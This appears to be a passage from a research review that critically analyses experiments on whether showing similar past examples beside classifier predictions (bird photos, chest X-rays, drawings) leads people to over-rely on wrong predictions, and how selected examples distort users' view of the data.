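When a prediction is wrong, persuasive selection should steer people to the wrong answer. These experiments gave that very few chances to happen. The two networks behind the butterfly experiment were each 97.5% accurate on the test images, so each got exactly one of the 40 wrong. (Another human-compatible version got all 40 right, and with that one the reversal could never have occurred.)

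We can infer almost nothing from the average accuracy for persuasive human-compatible examples about how people judged the one image the model got wrong. Thirty people judging 40 images gave 1,200 answers, and at 97.8% accuracy about 26 of them were wrong. Those errors could all have been on the image the model got wrong, which would mean that 26 of the 30 participants followed its mistake, or they could all have been on other images, which would mean that nobody did. The same reported accuracy is therefore consistent with over-reliance anywhere from 0% to about 87%.

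Comparing average accuracy under the two policies could hide the harm just as easily. People were 95.3% accurate under neutral selection. Suppose all 30 correctly judged the one image the model got wrong, and 26 of the 30 misjudged it under persuasive selection. That would lower average accuracy by about 2.2 points. If persuasive selection also removed every error on the other 39 images, the average would gain about 4.7 points, for a net rise of the 2.5 points that Liu and colleagues observed.

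The X-ray results constrain it even less. The ordinary classifier was 97.3% accurate, so it made about 17 errors on some 630 test images. The human-compatible versions were 95.4% to 97.1% accurate, which is roughly 18 to 29 errors, and Liu and colleagues don't state which version people used. Under persuasive selection with human-compatible examples, people were wrong 10% of the time. Even if they had followed every model error, those would make up less than half of their mistakes, and they could easily have made all of their mistakes on X-rays the model classified correctly. The median session lasted under four minutes, so each person saw only a small sample of the test images, and some may never have seen a model error.

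Reporting people's accuracy separately for cases the model got right and cases it got wrong would settle the matter, but neither the paper nor its appendix does this. Liu's dissertation repeats the study, also without separating the results, although an earlier chapter does so for other experiments. In one of those, people predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. For defendants like those the model had learned from, showing its predictions and highlighting the important facts raised agreement with right predictions from 78.2% to 85.0%, and agreement with wrong ones from 77.6% to 87.1%. An average over all the cases would have hidden the increase in agreement with wrong predictions.

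It is also unclear whether the butterfly screens ever reversed. In the simulations, the reader got a perfect score under persuasive selection with human-compatible examples, even with versions of the network that got one test image wrong. If the examples for that image had followed the wrong prediction, the reader should almost certainly have got it wrong too. The reader's sense of similarity may have differed from the network's on that image, or the simulation may have selected examples by the true label instead of the predicted one, in which case no screen would have been reversed. The X-ray simulations look more like the reader copying the model's predictions, since in three of the four versions its accuracy under persuasive selection was within 0.7 points of the model's own.

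### Better alignment makes wrong examples more convincing

The high accuracy under persuasive selection is fair evidence of metric alignment, but a person who clearly sees the contrast between a near example and a far one will see it just as clearly when the prediction is wrong.

In the X-ray results, average accuracy rose by 13 points, from 77.0% with the ordinary representation to 90.0% with the human-compatible one, but over-reliance could have risen too. If people followed the predicted label equally often whether it was right or wrong, a rough calculation implies that they followed about 79% of predictions with the ordinary representation and 92% to 94% with the human-compatible one, depending on the version. The share of wrong predictions they followed would have risen by the same amount.

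The assumption may well be wrong. The X-rays a model misclassifies could be unusual ones, for which even the nearest example in the wrong class looks unconvincing. The assumption can't hold exactly in the butterfly task, because people were slightly more accurate than the model. But nothing in the training method would make the examples less persuasive when the model is wrong.

Testing this directly would require showing participants far more model errors. With 10 wrong predictions among 40 test images, 30 participants would give 300 answers on the model's mistakes instead of 30. If they went from catching every mistake to following every one, average accuracy would fall by 25 percentage points instead of 2.5. Mishra and colleagues used the same proportion of wrong advice in their used-car experiment.

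## Do similar examples make people accept wrong predictions?

Similar examples often make people accept wrong predictions. In two experiments, people who saw similar past cases beside a model's prediction accepted more of the model's mistakes than people who saw the prediction without them. A smaller experiment seems to point the other way. Its participants did much better with similar cases than they had done alone, and where the model was wrong they did about as well as they had alone. But they could also see how the model had done on the similar cases, and they mostly caught its mistakes when it had got those cases wrong too.

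Unlike Liu and colleagues, the researchers in these experiments showed people the AI's prediction, so they could count how often people accepted a wrong one. None of the experiments tested persuasive selection, and most of their displays are closest to justification.

### Look-alike birds

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, asked laypeople to check the labels that image classifiers gave to photographs. Each screen showed a photograph with the model's label and a confidence score, and participants answered yes or no to whether the label was right. One set of photographs showed 200 bird species, and the other showed everyday objects and animals from ImageNet. About 60 people saw each type of display for each set. Each person judged 30 photographs, and half of the labels were wrong.

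One group saw only the label and the confidence score, which came from an ordinary classifier. A second group also saw up to five similar photographs from the training data. The second group's classifier found the 20 training images nearest to the new one and predicted the most common class among them. From those 20, the screen showed only the nearest images in the predicted class.

The classifier behind the patch-matched display cuts each photograph into 49 squares and finds the 50 nearest training images. It re-ranks them by how well their five best-matching squares fit the new photograph, then predicts the class by a vote among the top 20. The screen again showed five examples from the predicted class, but with boxes around the matching squares. Another group saw examples from the same classifier without the boxes.

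| Display (birds) | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | 89.9% | 41.2% |
| Nearest photographs | 96.3% | 33.2% |
| Patch-matched photographs, no boxes | 92.7% | 38.8% |
| Patch-matched photographs with boxes | 86.0% | 53.5% |

Some of these percentages follow from other numbers in the paper. Half of the labels were wrong, so the share of wrong labels that people rejected equals their accuracy plus their overall rejection rate, minus 50 percentage points.

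People who saw the nearest photographs accepted 66.8% of the wrong labels, compared with 58.8% for people who did not see them. Those who saw the photographs also accepted more of the right labels, so the two groups' average accuracy was almost the same (64.8% and 65.5%).

The effect was larger on ImageNet. People without examples rejected about 71% of the wrong labels there, and people with the nearest photographs rejected about 56%.

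### Why did the neighbours fool people?

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the nearest photographs resemble the new one as a whole, whether or not the prediction is right. They also found these photographs less varied than the patch-matched ones, so people had less chance of noticing a detail that didn't fit. In one case, both classifiers mistook a Sayornis (a kind of flycatcher) for an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw the nearest photographs accepted the label, and all three who saw the patch-matched ones with boxes rejected it.

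The choice of photographs probably matters less than this explanation suggests. Without the boxes, people who saw patch-matched examples rejected only 38.8% of wrong labels, still fewer than with no examples. Adding the boxes raised this to 53.5%. A second patch-matching method gave nearly the same result, 35.4% without boxes and 50.3% with them. The evidence on variety is also weak, because Nguyen and colleagues measured it only for birds that everyone got wrong with the nearest photographs and everyone got right with the boxes.

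Another reason they give fits these figures better. Some boxes fell on background or other uninformative parts of the picture, which may have made people doubt the model. The boxes may also have helped people find the small details that distinguish species.

A more serious problem is that the people who saw the nearest photographs and the people who saw none judged different classifiers, which made different mistakes. The nearest-neighbour classifier goes wrong when too many of the images nearest to the new one show the wrong species, so its mistakes tend to come with convincing look-alikes. The ordinary classifier's mistakes may have been easier to spot. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the different images and predictions could have affected the results. They also cite an earlier study by two of the same researchers, which used a single classifier and found that nearest neighbours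 helped people compared with no explanation.

Confidence scores probably don't explain why people accepted more of the nearest-neighbour classifier's mistakes, because those mistakes generally had lower scores. Judging by the accuracy the paper reports at each confidence level, about half of its mistakes on birds had a score of at least 50%, compared with about three-quarters of the ordinary classifier's.

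Before each bird, every participant, including those in the group without examples, saw six photographs of the species the model had predicted. The experimenters had not chosen these for their likeness to the new bird. The comparison is therefore between people who knew roughly what the predicted species looks like and people who also saw the birds of that species most like the new one. This makes it a better test of similarity than it first appears, though the classifiers also differed.

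### The same advice for everyone

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* avoids the problem of different classifiers. Its 274 participants were all asked to identify the same 12 birds and received the same advice, which was right for seven of the birds. They gave an answer before seeing the advice and a final answer afterward. One group saw only the advice, and the others also saw an explanation.

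The examples were the two nearest training images, shown without labels. They could have come from any species, but for nearly all of the 12 birds, both images showed the species the model had predicted.

| Display | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 88.8% | 41.1% | 66.9% |
| Highlighted features | 83.7% | 33.1% | 65.5% |
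| Two nearest images | 79.3% | 49.0% | 65.4% |
| Two nearest images with highlighting | 72.7% | 50.4% | 63.4% |

When people's first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer 11.2% of the time with the advice alone, 20.7% with examples, and 27.3% with highlighted examples. People also made better use of right advice when they saw examples, which is why final accuracy differed so little.

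The size of the effect is uncertain. The test pooled the two groups that saw examples, and the 95% confidence interval for the drop in self-reliance runs from 1.0 to 24.6 points. Still, the drop agrees with the result from Nguyen and colleagues, and differences between models can't explain it in this study.

In a second part of the experiment, people saw only an explanation and had to guess what the model had predicted. For wrong predictions with good-quality explanations, they guessed 33.6 points better with examples than with highlighted features. The results of the first part suggest that being able to tell what a model predicted does not make people better at catching its mistakes, since they can see which species the model matched the bird to and still agree with the match.

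### Two less direct tests

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested prototypes, which are small patches of training photographs that a model treats as typical of a class. One model, ProtoPNet, matches parts of the new photograph to patches from each species and adds up the similarity scores. Another, ProtoTree, arranges the patches in a decision tree. The study compared these with two kinds of heatmap, which colour the parts of a photograph that mattered most to the prediction. Fifty people per method saw bird predictions without species names and rated how confident they were that each prediction was right.

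People believed 53.6% of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions and 62.8% of ProtoTree's. With the heatmaps, they believed 57.6% and 67.2%, so neither kind of explanation was clearly better. The experiment had no group without explanations, because people who saw neither an explanation nor a species name would have had nothing to judge. So it can't show whether prototypes raised or lowered acceptance.

People can accept wrong predictions even when metric alignment is poor. ProtoTree's similarity scores had almost no relation to people's own ratings of the same matches (a correlation of 0.06), yet people believed nearly two-thirds of its wrong predictions. Better alignment might still make wrong examples more convincing.

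Kim and colleagues simplified the displays so that laypeople could follow them. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects to some of the changes, such as hiding the scores for how strongly each patch matched, which such models use in reaching a decision. People might have been more sceptical if they had seen that a match was weak.

Wang and Yin (2021) ran a much larger experiment in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, with tables of facts instead of pictures. They asked 782 people to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and 561 people to predict whether spruce or fir was the main tree in a patch of forest. Everyone answered 32 questions alone, saw the model's prediction, and answered again. Some people saw only the prediction, and others also saw one of four types of explanation, including nearest neighbours.

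*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* summarises the result as favouring feature-based explanations, which helped people accept right predictions and reject wrong ones. The examples did not have this benefit, though this isn't evidence that they did harm. The display always showed two past cases, one for which the model predicted the same class as for the new case and one for which it predicted the other class. So adding an other-class example doesn't automatically make people better at catching mistakes.

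### When the model's past mistakes are visible

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reports the most encouraging results. Its 26 participants either judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, from facts such as age and occupation, or guessed a person's profession from a short biography. The example display showed the two nearest training cases from any class. Each case came with its true label and the model's prediction, so participants could see whether the model had been wrong about it.

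Each participant first judged 16 cases alone. They then saw the same cases in a different order with the model's predictions. Eight of the predictions came with examples and eight with highlighted or weighted features. The model was right on 10 of the 16.

With examples, people's accuracy was 71.1% on income, up from 61.1% when they worked alone, and 71.2% on biographies, up from 60.0%. This was also better than the model, which was right on 62.5% of the cases. With features, people scored 60.6% on income and 64.4% on biographies. Copying the true label of the nearest neighbour would have given 63% on income and 60% on biographies in the test data, so participants must have done more with the examples than copy that label.

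Chen and colleagues asked participants to think aloud, and many explained their reasoning. When the model had been wrong on both similar examples, people took this as a sign that it was unreliable on such cases and trusted their own judgement more. Some also learned something new by comparing the cases closely. One participant rejected the prediction "teacher" because the biography mentioned the same sort of sophisticated art venues as the two examples, which were both biographies of professors.

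Chen and colleagues report how often people answered correctly for each kind of screen. Pooling their counts for the two tasks gives this picture:

| Model's record on the two neighbours | Right answers when the model was wrong | Right answers when the model was right |
|---|---|---|
| Right on both | Alone 13 of 33, with examples 9 of 33 | Alone 66 of 93, with examples 87 of 93 |
| Right on one | Alone 10 of 22, with examples 5 of 22 | Alone 22 of 37, with examples 27 of 37 |
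| Wrong on both | Alone 15 of 23, with examples 20 of 23 | Never occurred |

Of the 78 cases the model got wrong, people judged 38 correctly alone and 34 correctly with examples. Chen and colleagues describe this as maintaining accuracy, which is fair, since the difference is small and not significant. But the total combines two opposite changes. With examples, correct answers rose from 15 to 20 where the model had visibly failed on both neighbours, and fell from 23 to 14 on the other 55 cases.

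Even this favourable experiment shows signs of over-reliance. People tended to accept the model's mistakes when it had done well on both neighbours or had a mixed record on them. The counts are too small to prove much, and the fall may be due to the predictions rather than the examples. But the pattern fits the bird experiments, where nobody saw how the model had done on the neighbours.

Two failures were a reliable warning that the model was wrong. They appeared in 23 of the 78 trials in which it was wrong and in none of the 130 in which it was right. A single failure was much less useful. It did not help people catch wrong predictions, and it may have made them hesitate over right ones.

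Chen and colleagues call their numerical analysis exploratory and advise readers to look at the trends and not the p-values (0.07 for the gain on income and 0.04 for biographies). They recruited through Twitter and a technology company's message boards. Nearly three-quarters of the participants had graduate degrees, and 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning, so they may have been quicker than most people to see why failures on similar cases matter. Talking through each decision in front of a moderator probably also made them more careful than someone working alone.

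### Why do the experiments disagree?

Part of the disagreement comes from what each experiment used as its baseline.

| Experiment | Examples | Baseline | Result where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, birds | Up to five, all from the predicted class | Prediction alone | Rejections fell from 41.2% to 33.2% |
| *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* | Two nearest, nearly always from the predicted class | Prediction alone | People kept right answers less often, 79.3% against 88.8% |
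| Wang and Yin | One case from each predicted class, both predicted correctly | Prediction alone | No benefit from examples |
| Kim and colleagues | Patches typical of a class | Heatmaps | No clear advantage for either |
| Chen and colleagues | Two nearest from any class, with the model's record | No help at all | 34 of 78 right, against 38 of 78 alone |

Chen and colleagues had no group that saw predictions without an explanation, so their 10-point gains combine the effects of the prediction and the examples. The prediction alone might have produced much of the gains. In the experiment with 12 birds, advice alone raised accuracy from 59.7% to 66.9%, and advice with examples raised it from 58.1% to 65.4%. The comparison with features is fairer because both displays included the prediction, but an explanation can lead to better decisions than a misleading alternative and still be worse than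 no explanation.

The model's visible past errors, rather than the baseline, probably explain why people in the income and biography tasks were so good at catching certain mistakes. Chen and colleagues use this to explain why Wang and Yin found no such benefit. Wang and Yin's display showed only past cases that the model had got right, so people could not have learned from them that the model was unreliable on similar cases. Chen and colleagues also suspect that those examples were not always very similar to the new case, which would have made them harder to learn from.

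In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people who judged loan requests could see the three nearest past requests with the model's prediction for each. They could use these predictions to check whether the model treats similar applicants alike, but they would also need to know which applicants repaid to check whether the predictions were correct.

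Showing only examples from the predicted class has a similar drawback. Suppose 11 of the 20 nearest photographs show the predicted species and the other nine show the true one. The nearest-neighbour display would have shown five of the 11 and none of the nine, and the 55% confidence score would have been the only sign of disagreement. Chen and colleagues picked neighbours from any class, so contrary cases could appear. But Wang and Yin's result suggests that a contrary case helps less than one might hope if nothing on the screen connects it to a possible mistake.

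People are better at catching mistakes about things they know (71% for ImageNet and 41% for birds), but the nearest photographs reduced both figures, and reduced the ImageNet figure more. In the experiment with 12 birds, the displays produced different results only among people who could already do the task at least as well as the model. This makes some sense, because a persuasive wrong answer does more harm to someone who already knows the right one. The same study cites work by Morrison and colleagues in which examples that matched the model's wrong answer misled bird experts more than other people.

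Knowledge may matter more for what people can do with the examples. A layperson can't easily tell two sparrows apart, even with many pictures, but can understand that a model was wrong on both neighbours without knowing anything about sparrows. Chen and colleagues therefore expected showing this information to be especially useful to people who know little about the task. The five participants who had done worst alone improved from 43.8% to 52.5%, but five people are far too few to show whether that expectation is right.

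This is closely related to the effort of checking. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people decide whether to check a prediction by weighing the effort against the benefit. Comparing the plumage of six birds takes longer than comparing a true label with a predicted one, which takes a second or two. The boxes in the patch-matched display fit this account, since they raised the rejection of wrong labels by about 15 points for birds, where the distinguishing detail is often small, but by only 1 to 4 points for ImageNet. The combination of examples and highlighted features also fits, since it put the most on the screen and led people to abandon right answers most often.

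The experiments also differ in when people saw the prediction. Nguyen and colleagues showed it immediately, while the experiment with 12 birds asked people to answer first. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Trust is the Same* that other research on AI advice varies in the same way. Examples increased over-reliance in both experiments, so the order is unlikely to be the main reason for the conflicting results.

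*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* also cites an image experiment by Humer and colleagues that does not fit this pattern. In it, examples helped people identify wrong advice but not right advice. None of the experiments above showed people the same neighbours with and without the model's record on them, so the importance of that record is an inference from comparing quite different studies.

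The warning may also be hard to reproduce with image classifiers. Chen and colleagues used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and their forests still made mistakes on training cases. A neural network trained for long enough can get every training case right. Every screen would then show that the network was right about all the neighbours, even when its prediction for the new case was wrong. The neighbours would be informative only if they came from labelled cases that the network had not trained on.

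## Does showing examples from several classes help?

Showing examples from several classes helps people catch a model's mistakes, but it also makes them reject more of its correct predictions. In an experiment with bird photographs, people who saw five likely species caught mistakes more than twice as often as people who saw five pictures of the predicted species. However, half of the predictions in that test were wrong. If people behaved the same way with a model that is usually right, showing several classes would make them less accurate, though it could still be worth doing where missing a mistake is much worse than rejecting a correct prediction.

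### One picture from each likely species

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed this kind of display in *PCNN* (probable-class nearest neighbours). A classifier gives each of 200 bird species a probability. The policy shows one training photograph from each of the five most probable species, the one nearest to the new photograph in the classifier's representation.

One test photograph shows a lazuli bunting. The classifier gave indigo bunting a probability of 57%, blue grosbeak 24% and lazuli bunting 16%. The justification display would show only indigo buntings. The probable-class display would show one indigo bunting, one blue grosbeak, one lazuli bunting and two less likely birds, so users could compare the photograph with an example of the correct species.

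The right answer is usually there. The true species was the classifier's first choice for 85.86% of test photographs and among its first five for 97.48%. So when the first choice was wrong, the true species was one of the other four about 82% of the time. (With only two classes, the policy would pick the same pair as neutral selection, but here people also see the prediction.)

The same images can also improve the model. A second network scores how likely each image is to show the same species as the new photograph, and multiplying the classifier's probabilities by these scores raised its accuracy from 85.83% to 88.59%.

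### Did people catch more mistakes?

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues tested the display on 60 laypeople from their own institution. Each person judged 30 photographs, drawn at random from 300 that the improved model had labelled correctly and 300 that it had got wrong. The screen showed the model's label and five examples, and the person answered yes or no to whether the label was right. For 33 people, all five examples came from the predicted species. The other 27 saw one from each of the five likeliest species. (An appendix gives the group sizes as 35 and 25, but the number of answers fits 33 and 27.)

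| | Five examples of the predicted species | One example of each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
| Right predictions accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| Overall accuracy | 54.55% | 64.58% |

Over-reliance fell from about 78% to 51%, while under-reliance rose from 9% to 20%. Both differences are probably too large to be due to chance. If the spreads reported in the paper measure variation between participants, the first difference is about six standard errors and the second nearly four.

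The 10-point gain in overall accuracy slightly overstates the benefit. By chance, 53% of the predictions that the first group judged were wrong, compared with 50% for the second group, and both groups were less accurate on wrong predictions. If exactly half the predictions had been wrong for both groups, and each group's accuracy on right and wrong predictions had stayed the same, overall accuracy would have been 56.6% and 64.5%, a gain of about 8 points.

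The several-class display made people more suspicious of the predictions, but it also helped them tell right predictions from wrong ones. If the first group had turned 35% of their acceptances into rejections at random, they would have rejected 49.3% of the wrong predictions, the same as the second group. But they would have accepted only 59% of the right predictions, while the second group accepted 80%.

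Nguyen, Chen and colleagues think this is because people who see one species don't know that other, very similar birds exist. That is plausible, but people also saw one picture of the predicted species instead of five, which gave them fewer chances to find a convincing match. A third group shown only one picture of the predicted species would have separated the two explanations.

The experiment also had no group without examples, so it can't show that the new display is better than the prediction alone. In the earlier bird experiment by Taesiri, Nguyen and Nguyen, people who saw no neighbours were 65.5% accurate, about the same as the several-class group here. The comparison is rough because the participants and classifier were different, but the several-class display may do little more than undo the harm caused by look-alikes from the predicted class.

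On the other hand, the mistakes in this test may have been unusually hard to spot. The second network had already compared the new photograph with its neighbours and corrected many of the classifier's errors, so people judged the ones that were left. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues report that when this network wrongly classifies two birds as the same species, the birds often look very similar. People using the same display might catch more of an ordinary classifier's mistakes.

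### What if the model is usually right?

Few people would use a bird classifier that is wrong half the time. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues don't work out what their results would mean for a better one, but a rough calculation needs only the rates in the table. If *p* is again the model's accuracy, and people accept and reject at the same rates as in the test, their accuracy would be

- 0.9099*p* + 0.2228(1 − *p*) with five examples of the predicted species
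- 0.7978*p* + 0.4931(1 − *p*) with one example of each of five species.

The two are equal when 0.1121*p* = 0.2703(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.2703 / 0.3824, or about 0.71. If the model is right more than about 71% of the time, people are more accurate with examples from the predicted species alone.

The improved model was right on 88.59% of the full test set. With five examples of the predicted species, people's accuracy would be 0.9099 × 0.8859 + 0.2228 × 0.1141, or about 83%. With the several-class display, it would be 0.7978 × 0.8859 + 0.4931 × 0.1141, or about 76%. Someone who accepted every prediction without looking at the examples would be right about 89% of the time, more often than people using either display.

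| Out of 1,000 predictions | Right ones rejected | Mistakes missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 114 | 88.6% |
| Five examples of the predicted species | 80 | 89 | 83.1% |
| One example of each of five species | 179 | 58 | 76.3% |

Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, but one is often worse than the other. Rejecting a correct prediction might require an expert to take a second look, while missing a wrong one might leave a patient untreated. With the several-class display, people catch about 31 more mistakes per 1,000 predictions than with examples from the predicted species alone, but they also make about 99 more unnecessary rejections. The several-class display is therefore better if a missed mistake is more than about 3.2 times (99 / 31) as bad as an unnecessary rejection.

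Showing five examples of the predicted species looks much worse once accepting every AI prediction is included as an option. It is then best only when the cost ratio is between about 3.1 and 3.2. Accepting every prediction is best below that range, and showing examples from several species is best above it.

This happens because both groups rejected wrong predictions about two and a half times as often as right ones, but the several-class group rejected many more predictions overall. If rejecting predictions at that ratio does more good than harm, it is better to reject more of them; otherwise, it is best to reject none.

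These thresholds are rough because the study had only 60 participants. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 5, so the sliver can't be taken literally. The threshold also rises steeply with the model's accuracy. If the human rates stayed the same but the model were right 97.3% of the time, like the chest X-ray classifier that Liu and colleagues trained, a missed mistake would have to be about 15 times as bad as an unnecessary rejection, which may well be true of a missed pneumonia.

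### People may check less when mistakes are rare

The calculation's biggest weakness is its assumption that people would behave the same way when one prediction in nine is wrong as when one in two is. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) gives some reason to doubt this. In one of its experiments, 208 people looked for a letter T among similar L shapes, helped by a box that supposedly came from a machine learning model. The box was right between 50% and 95% of the time, depending on the group. The experimenters made up the errors, so a more accurate model didn't also make stranger mistakes.

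Sometimes the box marked an L in a picture that had no T. People could catch this error just by looking inside the box. They nearly always noticed it with the least accurate models, but significantly less often with the 95% accurate model. In a larger follow-up with models that were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, Matzen and colleagues found only a downward trend in how often people noticed, and it was not statistically significant.

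Psychologists have found a similar pattern when people search for rare things without a model's help. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that clinicians missed cancers when 1% of mammograms contained one, but clinicians found the same cancers when half of the mammograms did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as particularly stubborn and cites evidence of it in trained radiologists and airport screeners. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled data missed more targets but raised fewer false alarms as the targets became rarer.

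If people respond to a model's mistakes as they do to other rare targets, they would reject fewer predictions, both right and wrong, in ordinary use than they did in the bird test. If the several-class group had rejected half as many of each, it would have caught about 25% of the mistakes and rejected about 10% of the right predictions, almost exactly what the other group did. A better display could therefore lose most of its effect on over-reliance just because its users had stopped looking carefully.

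The threshold at which the several-class display overtakes the predicted-class one might still hold, though, because it depends on the ratio of extra rejections of right predictions to extra rejections of wrong ones. If rarity reduced both by the same proportion, which nobody has measured, the threshold would stay at about 3.2.

An error rate of one in nine may also be high enough to keep people alert. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) reports two experiments with 349 people in which trust in a classifier fell once its error rate went above about 4%. This measures people's opinion of the classifier rather than what they accepted from it. In the same experiments, people who saw similar past cases judged the classifier's mistakes to be more correct, which fits the over-reliance in the bird experiments.

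### An earlier test with drawings

Examples from rival classes had already performed poorly in a much larger experiment. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, studied 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where people draw a requested object and a program guesses what it is. Some users saw what the researchers call "normative" examples, which are other people's drawings of the requested object. Others saw "comparative" examples, which are similar drawings of different objects. Someone asked to draw an avocado might see other avocados as normative examples, or pears or potatoes as comparative ones.

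When the program failed to recognise a drawing, people who saw normative examples felt they understood it better and thought it more capable. Comparative examples didn't always improve people's opinion of the program. Cai and colleagues suggest that these examples sometimes exposed its limitations and may have surprised people. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) offer another possible reason in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*: people could see drawings from as many as three rival classes at once. They also note that neither kind of example had any effect when the program guessed correctly.

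This result is hardly relevant to over-reliance, though it looks like evidence against showing several classes. The users knew what they had meant to draw, so the program could not lead them to accept a wrong answer. The study measured their opinion of the program, and it seems reasonable to think less of a program that has just mistaken an avocado for a potato. If comparative examples expose a model's limitations, they might help someone decide whether to accept its next prediction.

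Delaney and colleagues also describe a small test by Goyal and colleagues that did measure accuracy. The explanations highlighted features of a bird, such as the colour of its beak, that distinguish its species from another. People were 77.8% accurate with these explanations, 74.3% with ordinary highlighting and 71.1% with no explanation. The test had only 26 participants, and the differences were not statistically significant at the usual level.

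### How many classes should be on the screen?

Five species is an arbitrary number and probably too many for most photographs. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues found that only about 2.5 species per photograph had a probability of at least 1%, so around half of the pictures on a typical screen would show birds that the classifier had practically ruled out. For one pine warbler, it gave the top two species 49% and 48% and the next three roughly zero, so two pictures would have covered the plausible species. When a prediction is right and the model is nearly certain, four pictures of other species may only raise doubts, which could explain some of the unnecessary rejections.

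A prediction set is a list of possible labels that gets longer when the model's confidence is lower, so the number of classes shown can vary from case to case. The usual method, conformal prediction, builds the lists so that they contain the true label a chosen share of the time, such as 95%. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) tested these sets on 600 people and found that people were more accurate with them than with no help or with lists of a fixed length. But when the model did particularly badly on some group within the data, the sets could also lower people's accuracy on that group.

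These sets contained labels without pictures. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a set doesn't show which of its labels are more credible. In one image-labelling experiment, some participants dealt with this by choosing their own label first and then checking whether it was in the set. Showing a past case beside each label would give people something to compare, and would be a natural next step from the bird display. There seems to be no published experiment on this, or any direct replication of the bird test.

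People may not ask for such a display either. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) reports another experiment with 600 people. Participants were willing to pay about as much for a fixed-length list as for a prediction set and, if anything, undervalued the sets.

*AIDE* (2024), the closest later work, selects examples with the same label as the new case and examples with the opposite label. Its study had 33 participants and no control group, so it can't show whether the examples improved anyone's decisions. It also covers only two-class tasks. With more classes, a designer could group the other classes together or show each one separately, but *AIDE* warns that showing them separately would give people a more complicated picture to keep in mind.

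It is also unclear which member of a rival class to show. The bird display uses the nearest one, which has the advantages of a near miss. Delaney and colleagues gave people handwritten digits that a program had misread, such as a 5 misread as a 3, and asked them to edit the image so that the program would get it right. People redrew the image to look more like a typical example of the correct digit, rather than making the smallest change that would work. A typical example of each rival species might therefore make more sense to people than the one that most resembles the new bird. However, the participants in that study already knew the right answer and were not deciding whether to accept a prediction.

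In *Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022), people predicted whether a classifier would label an image correctly. They did better when they could see the image's nearest neighbours in the classifier's representation, but there were signs that the neighbours also influenced how they classified the image themselves. If the several-class display has the same effect, a convincing rival species could lead someone to a wrong answer when they would have been right alone.

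## How do selected examples distort a user's view of the data?

Examples picked for their distance from one new case can make the classes look much further apart or much closer together than they are, and they hide how common each class is. Liu and colleagues warn that selected examples may leave people with a "distorted impression of the data distribution", but they did not measure this effect. Psychologists have found that many people take a selected sample at face value even when they know how it was selected, although reminders and vivid explanations help.

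A person can pick the more similar example without knowing anything else about the classes, so a distorted view of the data may not harm the decision at hand. The distortion matters more when they later judge a case without the system or need to know whether a case is unusual.

### The nearest and furthest cases can both be outliers

Suppose a single number again describes each case, but the collection now has 1,000 cases in each class. Class A follows a bell curve centred on 0 and class B follows one centred on 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. The classes barely overlap, and a line at 2 puts about 98% of the cases on the correct side.

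Among 1,000 cases on a bell curve, the most extreme one on either side lies on average about 3.2 standard deviations from the centre. The B cases, centred on 4, therefore run from about 0.8 to 7.2. For a new case at 0, a typical A, both policies show the nearest A, which is almost identical to it. Persuasive selection pairs that A with the B at 7.2, and neutral selection pairs it with the B at 0.8. Each policy shows one of the two most extreme B cases, and the user never sees a typical B.

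A person who picks the more similar example will correctly answer A under either policy. But if they also conclude that the boundary between the classes lies halfway between the two examples, they would put it at 3.6 under persuasive selection, and about 35% of all B cases would count as A. Under neutral selection they would put it at 0.4, and about 35% of all A cases would count as B.

Liu and colleagues recognise that neutral selection shows only a small region of the data and may lead people to neglect the rest. This narrow view does little harm when the new case really could belong to either class. It is misleading in easy cases, because neutral selection then finds the B in the whole collection that looks most like an A, which makes the classes look easy to confuse.

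With more data, the most extreme cases are further from the centre of their class. The most extreme case on one side is about 2.5 standard deviations from the centre in a class of 100 and about 3.9 in a class of 10,000. This effect may be weaker when the representation has many numbers. If 50 numbers varied independently, the furthest of 1,000 cases would be only about 1.3 times as far from the centre of its class as an ordinary case, compared with about four times as far with one number. The numbers in a real representation are usually correlated, so the actual effect is probably somewhere in between.

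### The same outliers keep coming back

In this collection, the B at 7.2 is the B furthest from every case the model labels A, so persuasive selection would show it with each of those cases. Neutral selection would show the B at 0.8 with about four in five new A cases. Seeing the same odd case repeatedly could easily make it seem typical.

Suppose a person sees equal numbers of new A and B cases, the model labels them all correctly, and the person averages all the examples with each label. The results would be roughly as follows.

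| | Average A | Average B | Gap between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Neutral selection | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Persuasive selection | −1.6 | 5.6 | 7.2 |

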